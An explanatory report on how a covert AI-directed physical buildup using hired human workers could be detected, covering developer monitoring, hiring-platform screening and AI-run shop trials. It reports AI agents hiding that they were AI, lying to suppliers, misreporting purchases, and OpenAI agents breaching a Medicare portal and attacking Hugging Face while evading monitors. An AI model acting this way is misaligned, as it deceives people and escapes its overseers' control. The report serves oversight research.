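# How covert AI-directed physical buildup through human workers could be detected

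## Why an AI would need human helpers, and what records they leave

A covert physical buildup is the gradual acquisition of sites, equipment, materials and labour for a hidden purpose. Governments have built weapons plants this way. AI systems can now send messages, spend money and run projects with little supervision. People who study AI risk therefore ask whether such a system could direct a buildup through workers and suppliers who might not know whom they were working for, and how long it would take anyone to notice.

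The checks that might catch a covert buildup exist mostly for other reasons. Banks look for money laundering, export officials for weapons parts, and hiring sites for fraud. AI developers monitor how customers use their models. A worker may also find a job odd and tell someone.

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools such as a browser, an email account and a payment card. It can do much of what a person can do through a website, but it cannot carry a box or tighten a bolt. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Lukas Petersson, whose startup Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of real shops, joking that there is "no API for a coffee maker" (an API is an interface through which one program operates another). For now, an agent has to rely on people for physical work, though it would need them less if capable general-purpose robots were common.

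A human proxy is a person who carries out physical or legal acts on the instructions of an AI system or any other hidden principal. The definition includes legal acts because a person or a company, not software, must enter into a lease or an employment contract.

A knowing proxy understands both that an AI gives the instructions and what the work is for. Such a person has the most to report but often the strongest reasons to keep quiet, such as pay, sympathy or fear of prosecution. An unwitting proxy is unaware of at least one of those two facts. Some unwitting proxies have been lied to about who the employer is or what the building is for, and those lies can be exposed by checking them. Others are merely incurious. A painter who gets an address, a colour and a deposit does not normally ask what will go on inside the building. Incurious helpers probably make detection harder, because they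 have not been told a lie that someone could check.

### RAND's four requirements and the reply to them

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its team of three asked whether an AI could kill every human being if it tried, and left aside whether one ever would. They worked through nuclear war, engineered pathogens and the deliberate heating of the planet with industrial gases. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they concluded that in any of these scenarios the AI would need:

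1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, that is, machinery under the control of software;
3. a way to keep itself running once no people are left to maintain it;
4. the capacity to persuade people, or trick them, into acting on its behalf without anyone detecting it.

Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and added that an AI that didn't meet all four requirements would fail. His version of the last requirement specifies how long the AI would have to hide its actions: "long enough for it to succeed".

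The gas scenario is the closest to a physical buildup. Vermeer estimates that it would take a few hundred megatons, which is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year but would still take an industry to produce. An AI would have to orchestrate the manufacture and, according to The Sociable, hide its intent, its actions and their effects throughout. RAND's team thinks threats of this kind would develop slowly enough for people to notice them, which seems plausible given these quantities. The team could not rule out extinction from pathogens, but it found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear weapons.

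The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on risks to human survival, published a reply a month later. It mainly objects that RAND chose the wrong threshold, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone; they show enough strength that the rest give in. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million, and was followed by the country's surrender. It argues that an AI that had gained control in a comparable way could then cause extinction by any means and at any pace. The group also doubts that three people can list the methods open to something much more intelligent than they are. It discusses human helpers only briefly, saying that an AI might rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire whomever it needed.

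The reply faults RAND for assuming that the pathogen scenario requires capable robots. That criticism seems mistaken if The Sociable reports RAND's text correctly, because the AI in that scenario needs either robots or human assistance. RAND can also fairly defend the threshold it used, since it was studying extinction, and Vermeer says explicitly that a societal collapse "was not enough for us".

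The two sides still disagree about how much an AI would have to build before it was too late to respond. Building a chemical industry would involve a great many people and shipments. A project that needed only enough strength to make a government yield could be far smaller and leave fewer records, and it would need secrecy only until it succeeded. The Observatory does not say how small such a project could be. Neither side measured how often hired helpers, banks or suppliers notice anything, although RAND's confidence about slow threats ultimately depends on it.

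### Trials in which AI agents hired and managed people

AI agents have openly hired people. The best-documented cases come from Andon Labs. The company began with an AI-run vending machine in the San Francisco office of the AI developer Anthropic. It then took a three-year lease on a shop in the same city and gave an agent, Luna, $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the task of making a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models.

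The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* quotes the company as saying that Luna took five minutes to set up profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, write a job description, upload the articles of incorporation as proof that the business existed, and post the listings. Luna interviewed applicants by phone, offered jobs to about half of them, and ended up with two full-time employees. To fit out the store, it found painters on Yelp and sent an inquiry, according to the company's description in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. While looking for a painter on the odd-job site TaskRabbit, it mistakenly picked Afghanistan from a dropdown menu.

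Even in this public experiment, some applicants reportedly did not realise at first that they were talking to an AI. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch post, adds that Luna did not tell candidates this when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring. According to Moneywise, Felix Johnson, one of the two who took the job, told reporters that he had been wary because of AI scams.

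Andon Labs repeated the exercise with a café in Stockholm. The agent, Mona, recruited baristas through Indeed and LinkedIn, held the interviews and found the suppliers, according to Euronews (2026). The café later passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

People still make some of the decisions in these businesses, although Petersson describes them as having no human decision-makers. He and his co-founder signed the San Francisco lease and helped with permits. Their staff still approve significant purchases, and Lichtenberg notes that the shop's workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August on the episode that drew most attention, which shows the same division of labour. An employee kept arriving late, on 17 of 23 shifts according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker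 For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Luna had written an attendance policy months before and apparently lost track of it. According to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*, researchers asked Luna to search its memory and judge whether the employee still suited the role; Luna then recommended dismissal, with a final warning as the alternative, and people reviewed the recommendation and held the conversation with the employee.

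Luna was also a poor manager. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months, when it had three employees. One of them said, "I have to boss the boss." Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop.

A smaller trial supports the same conclusion. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent, Cass, a payment card, email and about two weeks. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that Cass opened an online mug shop without being told how and sold nothing. Cass managed no staff, but agents can now find human workers through RentAHuman, a marketplace with more than 11,000 advertisements by Semafor's count. One agent helping to run a convention used a paid helper to bring beer.

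So an AI agent can easily move from software to paying people for work, at least for small jobs and with a real company behind it. Running the work well over months is harder, but it would be unwise to rely on that, since the models change every few months. None of these trials was a covert physical buildup. In the shop and the café, an organisation set up the agent, supplied its legal identity and watched what it did, so they don't test whether an outsider would have spotted a hidden one. The absence of a confirmed covert case among them is also weak reassurance, because an undiscovered buildup would not be in the news.

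### What an ordinary project leaves behind

Suppose someone rents a small warehouse and has it fitted out with shelving, workbenches, heavier wiring and a few machines. The job is ordinary, but it still passes through a series of detection points, which are places where a person or organisation routinely sees part of an activity and could flag it.

| Step | Who typically holds a record | What is in it |
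|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Job site or agency, applicants, the people who take the job | The advert, the account behind it, messages, interview calls |
| Payment | Bank, card company or payroll firm; later the tax office | Payer, payee, amount, date |
| Purchase | Supplier and its payment processor | Goods, quantities, buyer's name, delivery address |
| Shipping | Carrier; customs, if the goods cross a border | Sender, recipient, weight, declared contents |
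| Assembly | Workers on site, landlord, electricity company, permit office | The layout of the room, power use, drawings, the stated use of the building |

If the company that runs the AI model does so on its own servers, it can hold a record of every row, because each instruction and reply passes through those servers.

The Stockholm café left records with at least seven outside organisations. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* mentions contracts for electricity and internet, permits for food handling and outdoor seating, adverts on two job sites, accounts with wholesalers, and a Slack workspace for messaging the baristas.

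Each record contains little information, though. The bank can see that $900 went to an electrician, but not what the wiring will power. The carrier knows that a crate weighs 200 kilograms, and the electrician has seen the room once, when it was half finished. Apart from the principal and perhaps the AI developer, a worker who stays on site from the first delivery to the last is best placed to connect these details. Whoever signed the lease is the easiest person to find afterwards.

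The agent's own notes are a poor substitute for these outside records. Lichtenberg reports that when Andon Labs had an agent buy supplies for a conference, the agent lost track of several orders and marked items as bought when it had not bought them. Those errors came from confusion, but in the company's earlier vending-machine simulation, an agent also lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage, according to Daily Sabah. An investigator would therefore want the supplier's copy of the invoice.

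### From a record to a response

A record does nothing until somebody reads it, and reading it is only the start. Four stages are worth keeping apart:

- A signal is a trace, in a file or in someone's memory, that is likelier if a hidden project exists than if it does not.
- An alert is a flag that a rule or a person puts on a signal so that somebody will look at it.
- An investigation gathers further facts to find out what lies behind the alert.
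- An intervention changes what happens next: the bank freezes an account, the supplier refuses an order, the police enter the building.

An odd order can fail to lead to an alert at any step between the two. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs, whose AI agent ordered 120 eggs for a café kitchen with no stove, 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. The baristas put the oddest items on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of the customers. The orders were conspicuous, but they led to no alert because everyone there already knew an AI had placed them. Workers who did not know this might discuss the same deliveries, or might take them for a careless manager's mistakes.

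Stages can also be missing. The agent applied to the police for the outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the sketch back to get a usable drawing, and the application eventually succeeded. Fry's agent tried to buy 50 paperclips but could not get past a website's anti-bot checks. That was an intervention without a prior investigation, and its only consequence was the lost sale.

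Willison objects to experiments that waste the time of people who never agreed to take part, and wants human operators to stay in the loop for any outbound action that affects others. This rule would create a chance to detect a covert buildup when the AI first contacts workers, but only if the operator is honest and follows it.

Four measures describe how well a check performs. Coverage is the share of relevant events that the check examines at all. The detection rate is the share of examined events of the wanted kind that it flags. Multiplied together they give the chance that any one such event raises a flag:

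chance of a flag = coverage × detection rate

A supplier that screens 40% of its orders and recognises half of the bad ones among those will flag 20% of all bad orders. A check with a high detection rate can therefore still miss most bad orders if most orders are never screened. Any probability model that combines several checks starts from the same multiplication.

A false positive is a harmless event that a check flags. If a check produces too many, staff can't take its alerts seriously. For example, if ten of a million orders belong to a hidden buildup, a check that flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless orders will produce about 10,000 alerts, of which roughly one in 1,100 is real. Staff can tighten the rule to get fewer alerts, but they will then usually miss more of the ten.

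Time to detection is the time from the start of an activity until someone able to act recognises it, which may be long after the first alert. Suppose deliveries begin in January, a driver remarks on a strange crate in March, a bank analyst reads the file and closes it in June, and a police officer works out what the building is for in September. The time to detection is eight months. Whether that is fast or slow depends on when the builders would have finished.

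## Monitoring by AI developers

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can see more of a project than any supplier or bank. It may have the request that started the project, the shopping list, the draft job advert and the message to the electrician in one place, often before physical work begins.

The record includes prompts, which are the texts that a user or another program sends to the model, and tool calls, which are the model's requests to other software, for instance to search a shop's website or send an email. The results of tool calls come back to the model as text, so the developer can have both the order for 40 metres of cable and the shop's confirmation. Account details include an email address and the network addresses used to log in. Payment details show who pays for access to the model, but not who pays for the cable unless the agent makes that payment through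 a tool. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. If an AI had a hidden purpose of its own, this reasoning might be the most revealing part of the record, provided it accurately reflected what the model was doing.

The account holder is not always the user, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one account that turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some other users came through services with zero data retention, an arrangement under which nobody stores the content of the conversations. For any account, a developer knows about the physical side of a project only from what someone types or a tool returns.

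### From an automated flag to the police

People cannot read traffic on this scale, so software scans it first and a trust-and-safety team (the staff and software an online service uses to find and stop misuse) handles what it flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for ChatGPT. The automated tools include classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as "possible threat"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained reviewers then examine a flagged account, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or ban the account. A ban can extend to the same person's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

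Most cases end there and involve only OpenAI and the user. The company investigates a small number more deeply, using structured criteria, and notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar sequence, from detection through investigation and attribution to a ban. Some of Anthropic's leads come from its own tools and enforcement staff, and others from partners and public sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company's investigation of a fraud group in Cambodia also began with an outside lead, from WhatsApp. Developer monitoring is therefore not fully independent of the other checks, since OpenAI might have missed the group if WhatsApp had.

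OpenAI wrote its threshold for calling the police with violence in mind, so it is poorly suited to covert physical buildup. A project that rents a warehouse and buys machines has no named victim and no date for an attack. Reviewers might close the account for breaking the rules but find no reason to tell anyone outside the company.

Even when a developer detects and bans a violent user, it may not alert the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in Canada, and human reviewers banned it. They considered referring it to the police but did not find credible and imminent planning, so the police did not learn of the account. About eight months later, its owner allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy,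 told a Canadian minister in a letter that the company had since loosened its criteria and would now refer the same account. She also said that OpenAI discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public.

### What the published numbers count

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million account bans in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. These bans were for any breach of Anthropic's terms, including use from countries it does not serve, so the total is a poor guide to the amount of dangerous activity.

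Users appealed 398,000 of those bans and won 42,000 of the appeals, about one in ten. That rate doesn't show what share of all the bans were mistakes, because about 96% of the banned accounts never appealed. People who run a thousand fake accounts have little reason to appeal, and some innocent users will have given up.

Far fewer accounts have been studied closely. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, picking those for which it had enough detail. OpenAI counts networks rather than accounts, and the October 2025 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports more than 40 since February 2024. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists government requests for user data in the first half of 2026 (620 for records without content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests), but gives no figures for banned accounts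 or referrals to the police.

These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many harmful projects went through the models unflagged. The threat reports do show what kinds of misuse developers know how to find.

The misuse that AI developers reported in 2025 was mostly online crime and propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covers an extortion operation, the sale of ransomware and a North Korean scheme to get people hired under false pretences. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes bans over suspected deceptive employment schemes. The 2026 reports still include many cases of this kind. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that produced social media posts, most of which drew no engagement. But Anthropic's September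 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, adds categories for biological research and conventional weapons, and the cases in them come much closer to a physical buildup.

### Procurement, paid helpers and a rocket test

One case consisted almost entirely of purchasing. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to research suppliers and draft quote requests for goods with both civilian and military uses, including magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar wafers and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude and browser agents did much of the administrative work, collecting prices for roughly 40 items per tender. Anthropic eventually banned the account and acknowledged that such work is hard to identify because each request looks "individually mundane".

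The full record also included briefings to the director, which the manager had Claude write and which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic does not explain what led it to the account, but evidence like this is easier to act on than a request for a price. A careful principal would not put such things in writing. An AI directing a buildup for its own ends would also have no director to brief, so the nearest equivalent would be its reasoning.

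A model's reasoning trace can show a problem that nobody acts on. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, in conversations with at least 25,000 users. Over two weeks the personas sent about 2.36 million messages. The instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. In a few sampled exchanges the reasoning trace described the harm, but the model continued the conversation.

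The studio also recruited gig workers to do what the model could not, such as live video calls. It paid them per message, call and social media follow, and mixed roughly one real person with every three AI personas. This is the closest example in the threat reports of paid human proxies working alongside an AI, although people designed and ran the scheme. Anthropic could see the model's part in the operation in detail, but checks on how the studio recruited workers would have to come from elsewhere, such as job site moderation.

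The weapons cases show how physical work can show up in a developer's records. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes, one of them a guided rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic learned of the test through these requests for help. An agent managing a building project would similarly have to discuss late deliveries and failed wiring with someone, so a developer that kept the conversations would have many messages about the project to review.

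But someone has to recognise what the conversations are about. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its biological classifier, which was designed to stop novices from making known weapons, did little to hinder two projects on toxins and venoms. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably tell a user's intent in such highly technical research, and that it also needs evidence about who the user is. If intent is that hard to tell in research on toxins, it should be even harder to tell in conversations about shelving and electrical cable.

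Closing an account does not necessarily end a project either. In May 2026, Anthropic took down a platform that gave virologists unauthorised access to Claude, but the operator was back within days.

### How long disclosed incidents took to surface

Four cases have dates that allow a comparison. In two, OpenAI's own agents acted beyond their instructions during internal tests. The third is an espionage campaign, labelled GTG-1002 by Anthropic, that people carried out using Claude. The fourth, a shooting, is included because OpenAI had flagged the attacker in advance.

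| Case | Date of the act | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign GTG-1002 | September 2025 | Anthropic | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | February 2026 | OpenAI, which flagged the account | June 2025 | February 2026 |
| Access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
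| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it |

The developer noticed the espionage campaign within the month, faster than in the other cases. Anthropic later described the campaign as the work of a suspected state-sponsored group that had the model carry out attacks largely on its own. In September 2026, it wrote that every class of attacker it had investigated was by then working the same way.

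The Medicare case took much longer. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into the non-public part of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had opened patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's systems did not detect the intrusion, and the prime minister wants to know why.

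Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI emailed the warning to a mailbox for tips from the public at 2.42 am on 10 September. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of it nine days after the email was sent. The public learned of the breach on 24 September.

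The email came about 83 days after the intrusion. More than half of that time passed before OpenAI knew about it. The rest was a delay in telling anyone, which a faster detector would not have shortened.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion a day later, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left behind.

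OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test of the models' hacking ability. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after a server failed, another alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken control of it. They took the server offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response did not realise at the time what the agents' messages to each other meant. In all, 55 days passed between the first observation and 20 July.

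OpenAI now says that better monitoring would have caught the attack. It ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on stored records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI ran these tests itself on an incident it already understood, so the results probably overstate the tools' effectiveness somewhat. But they suggest that coverage was the main problem. OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning had concentrated on coding inside the company, and the agents in the hacking tests ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have.

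The company is extending this monitoring and aims to cover every model that has access to tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious flag is a false positive, they are supposed to pause the activity. This strict rule will be hard to keep if the system produces many false alarms.

Outsiders have checked only part of the account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came before that week, so the evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

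In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an agent pressured a real software maintainer. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, refused. The agent needed someone's cooperation, as it would in a physical buildup, and a person stopped it where software might not have. But a refusal stops one request, and it helps uncover a project only if the person who refuses also tells someone.

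Apart from the shooting, all of these were digital acts, so they show how attentive the developers were but not how visible physical work is. Physical work could be easier to notice, because drivers and neighbours see it, but harder to reconstruct afterwards. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing stored runs two months later, and nobody can replay deliveries to a warehouse that way. The table also includes only cases that somebody found and made public, so the longest delays may be missing.

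### Models that no developer monitors

All of this depends on the developer running the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces, and run the model on private hardware. A person who does this sends the developer no prompts, tool calls or payments, and has no account for the developer to close.

Anthropic's September report describes several projects that were moving toward tools that run outside the developer's systems. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the design but did not shut the platform down. A Chinese defence researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and a group in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that worked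 offline.

People with access to local models do not always prefer them. OpenAI's June report notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally deployed open-weight models, yet the operators OpenAI banned had been using ChatGPT. Perhaps the hosted model was better or more convenient. Developers can monitor such operators while they use hosted models, but will lose coverage if open-weight models become good enough for the work. Open-weight models also have defensive uses, and Hugging Face stopped the July attack with help from a Chinese one.

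If, for illustration, half of all covert projects ran on private hardware, even perfect monitoring by every developer could flag at most half of them. The other half would still have to hire and pay workers and buy and ship goods, which would leave records with job boards, banks and suppliers.

A project can also divide its work among several hosted models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work and rarely limit themselves to one platform. Each developer then sees only part of the work, and someone has to combine the parts. OpenAI and Anthropic share some findings with each other and with other companies, but they choose what to share.

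Outsiders also cannot tell whether a developer that publishes nothing monitors its customers carefully or hardly at all, and they cannot include its bans and delays in any estimate. An incident like the one in Australia could stay in its logs indefinitely unless a victim, a regulator or an employee with adequate protection speaks up.

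## Screening on the platforms where people are hired

A developer receives no data from its AI model when the model runs on private hardware. But if the model recruits through a hiring site, the site's operator receives the advert, the account details and usually the messages that follow, and can take the advert down before anyone starts work. The operator only learns of jobs that go through its own site. Luna, for example, found the painters for its shop on Yelp, and an agent could also email a local builder directly.

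### How a marketplace checks a job

A labour marketplace can start by checking the client's identity through a personal document, company papers or a valid card. Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, has guidance on ID verification in its *Trust & Safety Hub*. Fiverr's *Our Community Standards* allow each user only one account, and Fiverr can permanently suspend users who break this rule. Two accounts that share a card or document are therefore a sign that one user may be breaking it.

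These checks verify a person or a company, even when an agent writes the adverts. Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent can hire people through Fiverr or Upwork once its user hands over login or card details. The platform has then verified the user, who may not know what the agent is posting. Luna's company papers were genuine, so even a careful reviewer would have found nothing false in them.

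Software can search the text of a job posting for forbidden content. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* bars people from requesting tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others. The *Posters Community Guidelines* of Airtasker, a similar odd-job site, require a clear scope, time and budget. They also restrict the sharing of contact details to private messages sent after someone has accepted an offer. This protects users' privacy and keeps early conversations where the platform can read them.

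An account's behaviour can look odd even when every advert is acceptable. Twenty jobs posted in ten minutes suggest a script, and a sudden change of country suggests a stolen login. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lets the company block activity that it merely suspects of misuse. An older version made users responsible for any script they ran and banned bots that posed as workers to complete tasks, but the ban was not aimed at software that acted as an employer. The marketplace stopped taking new customers in July 2026.

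Workers can report things that software cannot detect, because they visit the building and hear the instructions, but most people who have something to report don't report it. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Paying to get paid* (2024) counts about 20,000 reports of "task scams" in the first half of 2024 and notes that most fraud goes unreported. Those victims had reason to complain because they had lost money, while a worker who is paid as promised for putting up shelves has almost no reason to.

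People review the flags and complaints. Upwork, another freelance marketplace, has a trust-and-safety team that investigates violations and responds with anything from an explanation of the rules to a permanent block. As with a developer's ban, no one investigates the project itself after a block unless the team tells someone else.

Two other marketplaces have rules closer to what a search for hidden projects would need. Toloka's *Guidelines for posting compliant tasks* require anyone collecting data from workers to state the purpose of the collection and name the real entity behind it. Terac lets software use its marketplace through an API. Under its *Opportunity Policy*, Terac invites clients to ask about doubtful jobs before submitting them, and it can withdraw API access after repeated or severe violations.

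Policies like these show what a platform forbids and how it may respond. To estimate coverage or a detection rate, one would also need to know how many posts the software scans, how many the staff read, and how many forbidden posts are discovered later.

### A marketplace built for AI employers

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that the site took a day and a half to build with AI coding tools. A developer connects an agent through an API or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. The agent searches profiles by location and hourly rate, then messages a worker or posts a job, which the site calls a bounty. The site holds the payment in escrow until the worker sends back a photo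 or other proof, and the agent can then release it automatically.

Early jobs were mostly errands. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists holding up a sign in a crowd for $100, reviewing an Italian restaurant and collecting a registered package from a post office.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, the independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) give the only detailed measurement of what was on the site. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 posts that the site's public interface returned, the oldest from 5 February. One post can ask for hundreds of workers, and together these offered 12,049 places. The home page showed exactly that number as its total of bounties, so it was probably counting places rather than posts. The 11,300 active bounties in Becher's article and Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 advertisements may also be counts of places.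 If so, the site carried a few hundred jobs at a time, few enough for one moderator to read in a day.

Each account's identifier shows how it reached the site. The web page accounts for 204 of the posts, the API for 52 and MCP for 47. Software posts directly through the API and MCP, which together carried 99 posts, or 32.7% of the total. Mehta and Deshkumar reasonably call this share a lower bound for automated posting. It is neither a lower nor an upper bound for posting by autonomous AI, because a person can post through the API with a simple script, and an agent that operates a browser looks like any other web user.

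The timing of the programmatic posts suggests that software wrote them. The median gap between consecutive posts was four minutes for programmatic posts and about 34 minutes for web posts, even though there were twice as many web posts. One MCP account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three display names, one of them "Claude". Some posts told workers to send their results to a network address that always refers to the machine using it, which a person would be unlikely to write.

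None of this shows who decided to post the jobs. Becher cites a WIRED journalist, Reece Rogers, who tried to find work on the site and concluded that human founders were micromanaging supposedly autonomous agents to promote their own startups. One agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours about delivering flowers and marketing material, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reports that many posts came from people advertising their own services or complaining about the website, rather than offering jobs.

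### Six kinds of abuse and seven rules

Two coders separately read all 303 posts and marked each one as relevant to security or not. They discussed the posts they disagreed on, and if they still disagreed, they marked the post as not relevant. They then sorted the relevant posts into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Posts | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email and phone accounts in bulk |
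| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as someone else in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographing a glacier with location data attached |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 people |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assistance with one-time passwords |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

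Nothing seems to have stopped these posts. Those asking for up to 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for their full term, and several of the problematic posts carried the site's "certified" badge. But the amount of abuse was not unusual for such a site. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved work of this kind, a larger share than they found on RentAHuman.

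They then wrote seven simple screening rules and ran them over the same 303 posts.

| What the rule looks for | Posts flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Wording about creating accounts | 8 | 0 |
| Shared login details | 4 | 0 |
| Payment or contact outside the platform | 18 | 0 |
| Wording about login codes | 1 | 0 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 0 |
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 1 |
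| Paid follows on social media | 5 | 0 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 1 |

The rows add up to more than 52 because some posts broke more than one rule. Of the 52 flags, 51 were correct, and the screening caught every post that the coders had marked as relevant. These results show that RentAHuman could have removed its crudest posts with very little effort.

Mehta and Deshkumar's study doesn't show how well their rules would work on other posts. They wrote the rules after they had finished the labels, which they present as a safeguard against circularity. That order kept the rules from influencing the labels, but anyone who has read all the bad posts can write rules that fit them. A fair test would use posts from March that nobody had seen when the rules were written. The safeguard was also incomplete, because the rules flagged two posts that one coder had found borderline, and after another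 discussion the coders counted both as relevant.

The false-positive rate is also uncertain. One false positive among the 252 harmless posts is a rate of 0.4%, but with a single case the true rate could easily be as high as 2%. On a site with a million harmless posts, a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 false alarms, and 2% would mean 20,000. The count also leaves out obvious tests and spam, which a working filter would have to handle.

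The paper's counts of abusive posts do not match. The six classes add up to 35 posts, or possibly only 33 different ones, since two posts belong to two classes. But the rules have 51 true cases, at least 16 more, and the paper does not explain where the others belong. Abuse therefore made up somewhere between 11% and 17% of the posts.

The agreement between the coders is probably overstated too. Mehta and Deshkumar report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for the first decision, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

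kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

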